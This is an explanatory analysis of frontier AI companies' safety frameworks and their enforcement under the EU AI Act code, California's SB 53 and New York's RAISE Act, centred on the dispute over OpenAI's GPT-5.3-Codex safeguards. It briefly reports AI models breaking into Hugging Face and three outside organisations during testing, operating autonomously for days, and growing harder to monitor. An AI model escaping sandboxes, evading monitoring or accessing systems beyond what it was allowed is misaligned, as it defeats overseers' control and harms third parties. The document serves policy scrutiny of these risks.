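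Anthropic is right about the text in force, because it had withdrawn the promise seven months before releasing Opus 4. Even the old wording might not have applied, as a reader of Lovely's article suggested, because Anthropic never determined that Opus 4 had crossed the ASL-3 threshold. The better complaint is that the company gave so little notice of the change. Its main version history did not mention the removal, which appeared only in a marked-up PDF linked from that page.

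The change to ASL-3 security came much closer to the release. Eight days beforehand, Anthropic widened the group of insiders its controls did not have to stop. Lovely considered this a more significant retreat than the one over ASL-4. Here too, the company could be judged only by the newer, weaker standard. Its spokesperson rejected the idea that it could update the policy at any time, saying that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This procedure guards against careless changes but still lets the company deliberately change a requirement just before it would apply.

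According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. A company can openly make such changes without violating its commitments.

A company can also have two sets of promises, and anyone checking its conduct then has to decide which set to check it against. Shortly before California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher calls the new framework significantly thinner than the policy because it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them.

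### GPT-5.3-Codex

The best-documented dispute is over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. The disagreement depends on how to read one row of a table.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model passed the company's thresholds on all three cyber tests. OpenAI could not rule out High capability, so it took a precautionary approach, as it had in biology the year before.

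OpenAI made the promise in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. The safeguards it requires for models with High cyber capability include protections against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". Among the risks of such models, OpenAI lists more frequent and more automated cyberattacks. It adds that a model able to get past the company's sandboxes and monitoring could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, compromise OpenAI's ability to manage every other risk. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for a cyberattack, without human direction.

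The two sides agree on most of what OpenAI did. It monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it wrote in the system card that such monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal risks. The two sides disagree about whether High cyber capability alone required more than this monitoring.

The Midas Project says it was. The condition in the safeguards column is large-scale internal use, and it does not include autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, and Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, also found the wording unambiguous. So did the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*.

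OpenAI reads the two columns together. It says the misalignment safeguards address the risk that involves autonomy, so it needs them only for a model that has both abilities. The company called its wording ambiguous and promised to clarify it in future versions.

This reading has some basis. OpenAI's method is to match safeguards to risks, and a model that can't work for long on its own is unlikely to cause the harm described. A second table in the framework also links the two ideas. One potential response it lists for long-range autonomy is for OpenAI to require a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High in any category.

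However, the critics have the better reading of the framework. It lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI could use to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are good enough. That suggests OpenAI should present evidence of the model's lack of autonomy in a Safeguards Report and let the Safety Advisory Group judge it. OpenAI instead used the lack of autonomy to argue that it didn't need the safeguards.

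Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, the company still had to establish that the model lacked long-range autonomy, and it acknowledged having no robust test for this. It relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, and on the judgement of its own experts.

The other evidence in the system card is mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, and OpenAI took the results to suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers saw the model produce new findings after tens of hours of analysis. But it solved none of the problems when Irregular, an outside security company, tested it on multi-stage attacks.

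Mowshowitz argues that a company that can't rule out a capability should assume the model has it. OpenAI had just followed that rule for cybersecurity, adding safeguards when it was unsure about the model's hacking ability. It was also unsure about the model's autonomy but did not add safeguards for that, and it is hard to justify the difference.

The dispute had legal consequences because California's law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The state Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

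Nolan (2026) returned to the subject in July, after the break-in at Hugging Face, in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*. OpenAI and its critics were still arguing, and there was no ruling to report. The models involved in the break-in had reportedly operated on their own for days, which would seem to meet OpenAI's condition about autonomy. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now.

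Several experts also told Nolan that the models appeared to have reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. OpenAI did not say whether they had, but said it would publish a technical report after its review. Johnston thought a plain reading of the threshold supported the experts but conceded that the wording was open to dispute. Part of the threshold concerns unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used in the break-in qualified.

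The Iowa Attorney General (2026) raised the incident in a letter to OpenAI on behalf of several states, released in August, and wrote that the company had failed to confirm that its testing environment was really isolated. That criticism is serious, but it does not settle what the disputed row means.

Mowshowitz also points out that the law has an unwelcome effect, because it penalises OpenAI for having made good commitments and for being honest about not meeting them. If the company had promised less in 2025, its critics would have had much less basis for criticism.

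### How much the documents promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the AI risk management nonprofit SaferAI, measured how much each company had promised. It scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria and gave reasons and quotations from the frameworks for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

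They also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best practice for each criterion found in any of the twelve documents.

| Area | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: how much risk is acceptable, and how to measure it | 17% | 39% |

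The gap is widest in governance, even though companies could copy established arrangements from other industries. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. In analysis, even the best practices combined reach only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. For important steps such as a pause in development, most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", which make it hard for an outsider to show that a company has broken its promise.

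The highest SaferAI score among the six frameworks that contain all nine of METR's elements was only 34%, because SaferAI's 65 criteria require much more detail than METR's elements do.

The study has two main limits. It grades documents, so it can't show how a company behaves. A company may be more careful than its framework requires, or may ignore the framework altogether. The standard also comes largely from older industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking, which had decades to develop their methods and often learned from accidents. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The figure of 54% partly weakens this objection, because at least one AI company has already put each of those practices in writing. But no company has yet combined them, so the figure doesn't show that this would be easy.

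### What an outside reviewer could add

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that by leaving these judgements to the company it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because acknowledging such capabilities could force a very costly slowdown. Gallagher reports that Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under that pressure, but people outside the company have no good way to confirm this.

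One remedy is a third-party compliance review, in which an independent body examines whether a company is following its own framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risk. Anthropic and G42 had already committed to commission compliance reviews when the paper appeared.

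A reviewer could read internal reports, interview staff and inspect monitoring systems. In the most thorough review that Homewood and colleagues propose, the reviewer turns the framework into a detailed list of controls, then checks whether the company has each one in place. A reviewer who made such a list from OpenAI's framework in 2025 would probably have found the ambiguity over autonomy before any model reached High in cybersecurity, because writing down a control requires deciding when it applies. The reviewer could also have checked what OpenAI's staff understood the row to mean when they wrote it.

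Reviews take up the time of senior staff, employees may hold back in interviews, and a mistaken review could give false reassurance. Reviewers may also see information that would help a thief. Homewood and colleagues cite an insider at Amazon Web Services who noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data. Companies can reduce this risk by limiting and logging what each reviewer sees, as banks and cloud providers already do.

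A compliance review would also do little about a weak promise. Gallagher thinks an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance with its Frontier Compliance Framework, because the company designed it to be easy to pass. Addressing that problem takes an adequacy review, or minimum standards set by someone other than the company.

In late 2026 two companies gave outside evaluators much more access than before. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff members access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish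 independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These arrangements provide much of what a compliance review needs, especially inside access and the right to publish. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. The comparison describes their access better than their power, because bank examiners report to an authority that can order the bank to change. A compliance review must also go through the framework and judge whether the company followed it. OpenAI agrees on a scope with each of its assessors, and whether any of them does this depends on that scope.

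## What the EU code, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require

Under the new rules in the EU, California and New York, each company still writes its own framework. The rules differ in how much they prescribe and in what a regulator can do about a weak framework.

| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | AI Act (binding) and its code of practice (voluntary) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 |
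| Who needs a framework | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 training operations | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | The same as California |
| Main contents | Measurable risk tiers, safeguards for each tier, forecasts | The company's approach to ten topics | The same ten topics, "in detail" |
| Who sees it | The EU's AI Office, and in some cases the public in summary | The public | The public |
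| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Enforcer | European Commission | Attorney General | Attorney General, with a new office for filings |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
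| Start | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

### The EU's voluntary code and binding law

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. It adds duties for models with systemic risk, its term for large-scale risks from the most capable of these models. Article 55 requires their developers to evaluate the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act leaves the details to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025.

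Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they have to obey the Act either way. Signatories can show that they comply by following the code, while other companies have to prove compliance some other way, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

The part on frameworks is the code's Safety and Security chapter, whose text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signatories promise to adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework and to complete it at least two weeks before they put a model on the EU market. It must contain:

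- the points during a model's development at which the company will run quick tests;
- tiers of risk, with reasons for them, and an outline of the safeguards each tier requires;
- a forecast of when the company will have a model above the highest tier it has reached so far;
- whether governments or other outsiders have a say in decisions to go ahead, and how;
- who is responsible for managing the risks, and how the company will update the document.

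Measure 4.1 requires a company to define the tiers in terms of what a model can do, make them measurable, and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The company must then decide whether the model's risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

The EU code would fill some of the gaps in the companies' own documents. In April 2025 OpenAI had not specified its safeguards for Critical models, whereas the code requires at least an outline for every tier. The code also requires every signatory to assess four risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework three months before the code was published. Each company still chooses where a tier begins and how much risk is acceptable.

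Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere signed the whole code. So did Mistral, which had published no framework despite the Seoul commitments. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the transparency and copyright obligations. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer is on the Commission's list.

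### The Commission's first cases

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order a company to reduce a risk, take a model off the EU market and impose fines. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

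The break-in at Hugging Face soon became the first test of these powers, along with a case in which an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

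Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The Commission may not have the power to act on these incidents. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both break-ins happened during testing. However, Article 55 requires developers to manage systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", and Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The code supports that reading, since its signatories accept that they should manage risk throughout a model's life, including before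 release. But a voluntary code can't extend the law, and several lawyers think the exemption applies. If they are right, the Commission can't punish a company for the most serious incidents of 2026, though it could have if the same models had been on sale.

### California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. A year earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. SB 1047 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to hire outside auditors every year, and it would have let the Attorney General sue over harm a model caused. SB 53 has none of these provisions. It is mainly a disclosure law, but it also requires companies to comply with what they disclose.

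SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, according to the enacted text on the legislation-tracking site GovBuddy (*SB 53*, 2025). Theframework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside testers, the security of unreleased weights, and risks from models used internally. The law does not specify how high a threshold may be or how strong a safeguard must be.

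The company must review the framework every year. Within 30 days of making a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification. With each new frontier model, it must summarise its risk assessments, their results, and the other steps it took to follow the framework. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A company that makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance breaks the law, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

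SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly. An incident qualifies if a theft of model weights or a loss of control over a model leads to death or injury, or if a catastrophic risk causes actual harm. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The only other reportable incident is one in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

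So if a model enters another company's systems without injuring anyone or causing enormous damage, SB 53 would require a report only if the model had also deceived its developer in the required way. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover OpenAI's hack, an omission that Wiener calls a mistake. The EU code, by contrast, requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. Even if a company does not have to report an incident in California, it could still have violated its own framework by letting the incident happen.

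SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but mainly employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier version covered employees in general, and Winshell (2025) criticises the late change in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. An engineer who discovers a danger outside their own duties has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Covered employees get strong protection. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway.

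Only the California Attorney General can seek civil penalties under SB 53. In September 2026 that office subpoenaed OpenAI in a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026)). In November it sued OpenAI, accusing the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026)). SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the state's older consumer laws prohibit misleading statements more generally, so such a case need not depend on SB 53. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have imposed a penalty under SB 53.

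### New York

The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much closer to SB 1047. It prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). She signed it on 19 December 2025 only after lawmakers agreed to amend it.

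Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. It replaced the bill's main text with one largely copied from California's SB 53, removing the prohibition and cutting the fines by 90%. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, earlier drafts included whistleblower protection and outside audits, but the final Act, unlike SB 53, has no whistleblower protection of its own.

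In other ways New York went further than California. The New York State Senate's amendment, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. It uses California's definition of an incident, so reports will be due sooner but won't cover more kinds of event.

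The larger difference is a permanent office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Large frontier developers must file a statement with the office, identifying their owners and contacts, before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. They also fund the office. It can issue rules, including new reporting and publication requirements, so it could ask for more detail without waiting for the legislature. It has no explicit power to reject a framework or stop a release because a model is dangerous.

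### Attempts to override the states

Congress could override the state laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, however, and Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

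Congress considered overriding state AI laws again in 2026, this time while adding federal duties. A bipartisan House draft in June proposed overriding state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Such a law could be stricter than the state laws it replaced, since neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets the state block a model.

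Neither draft had become law by early December. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but thinks a federal standard has become possible. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Whom the thresholds cover

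Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and offers it in the EU, California and New York. The model is above both compute thresholds. The company's duties then depend on the combined revenue of the company and its affiliates in the previous calendar year. The table assumes that New York's law is in force.

| Duty | Revenue of $600 million | Revenue of $300 million |
|---|---|---|
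| EU duties for systemic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Framework under state law | Yes | No |
| Basic facts about each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Summary of risk assessments and their results | Yes | No |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Civil penalties for breaking these state duties | Yes | No |

As the last row shows, the penalty clauses in both state laws apply only to large frontier developers, although both laws also require the smaller company to report incidents and forbid it to mislead the public about catastrophic risk. EU fines can apply to both companies. The maximum would be $18 million for the larger company, which is 3% of its turnover, and €15 million for the smaller one, because 3% of its turnover would be only $9 million.

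Training compute is a poor indicator of how dangerous a model is, and it is becoming less reliable. In December 2026 Anthropic wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Those models appear to fall outside the main duties of both state laws.

Whether they do depends on what Anthropic counted. Both states add up the computing power used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A model that took 7 × 10^25 operations in its original training and 4 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning would total 1.1 × 10^26 and exceed the 10^26 threshold, although neither stage does so alone. But the definitions don't explicitly cover the computing power that a larger model uses to generate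 training material for a smaller one. New York's June 2025 bill covered some models made this way, but the amendment dropped that clause.

Anthropic would remain covered as long as it had trained, or started to train, one model above the 10^26 threshold. But the main duties apply to "frontier models", so a covered company could release a highly capable model below the threshold without publishing the risk summary or having to report an incident involving it. California's whistleblower provisions are an exception, because they cover dangers from any of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, whatever their size.

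The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations may become too low. The experts who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models could soon exceed the threshold. But the Commission can change the threshold, and can also designate models below it based on their capabilities. California's Department of Technology must recommend updated definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

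### Should a state enforce promises that companies write themselves?

California and New York penalise companies for breaching their own frameworks, which gives companies a further reason to word them vaguely, such as by writing "may" instead of "will". SaferAI had found vague wording to be common before either law took effect, so the laws did not create the problem.

The companies can also change their commitments. If SB 53 had been in force when Anthropic narrowed its security commitment eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the company could have made the change lawfully and, under the 30-day rule, waited until 22 days after the release to explain it.

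Supporters of disclosure can reply that in 2025 no legislature knew which thresholds to impose. Even Anthropic was unsure about Opus 4 after testing it, and a statute with fixed tests would soon have been out of date. Senator Scott Wiener's July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presents SB 53 as following the "trust, but verify" approach of the governor's expert working group. Companies disclose what they do, and lawmakers can set standards later with better evidence.

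Critics could challenge OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex only because the company had published both what it had promised and what it did. SB 53 requires large developers to publish both, and penalises them for lying in these disclosures.

Verification is the weaker half of the approach. According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), one version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed the requirement. The state now sees mostly what companies choose to write in their summaries, unless an employee speaks up or the Attorney General investigates. The EU has better tools for checking but relies on similar material. Uuk summarises a complaint, made in an open letter to EU leaders, that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations.

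The objection is right about the incentive, but removing the duty to comply would be a poor remedy, because a company could then publish an impressive framework and ignore it. It would be better to limit how vague a framework may be. The EU code's requirement for measurable tiers is meant to do this, and New York's new office could help by demanding more detail. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's yearly revenue, which is probably too little to make a company weaken a promise it wants to make or keep one that has become expensive.
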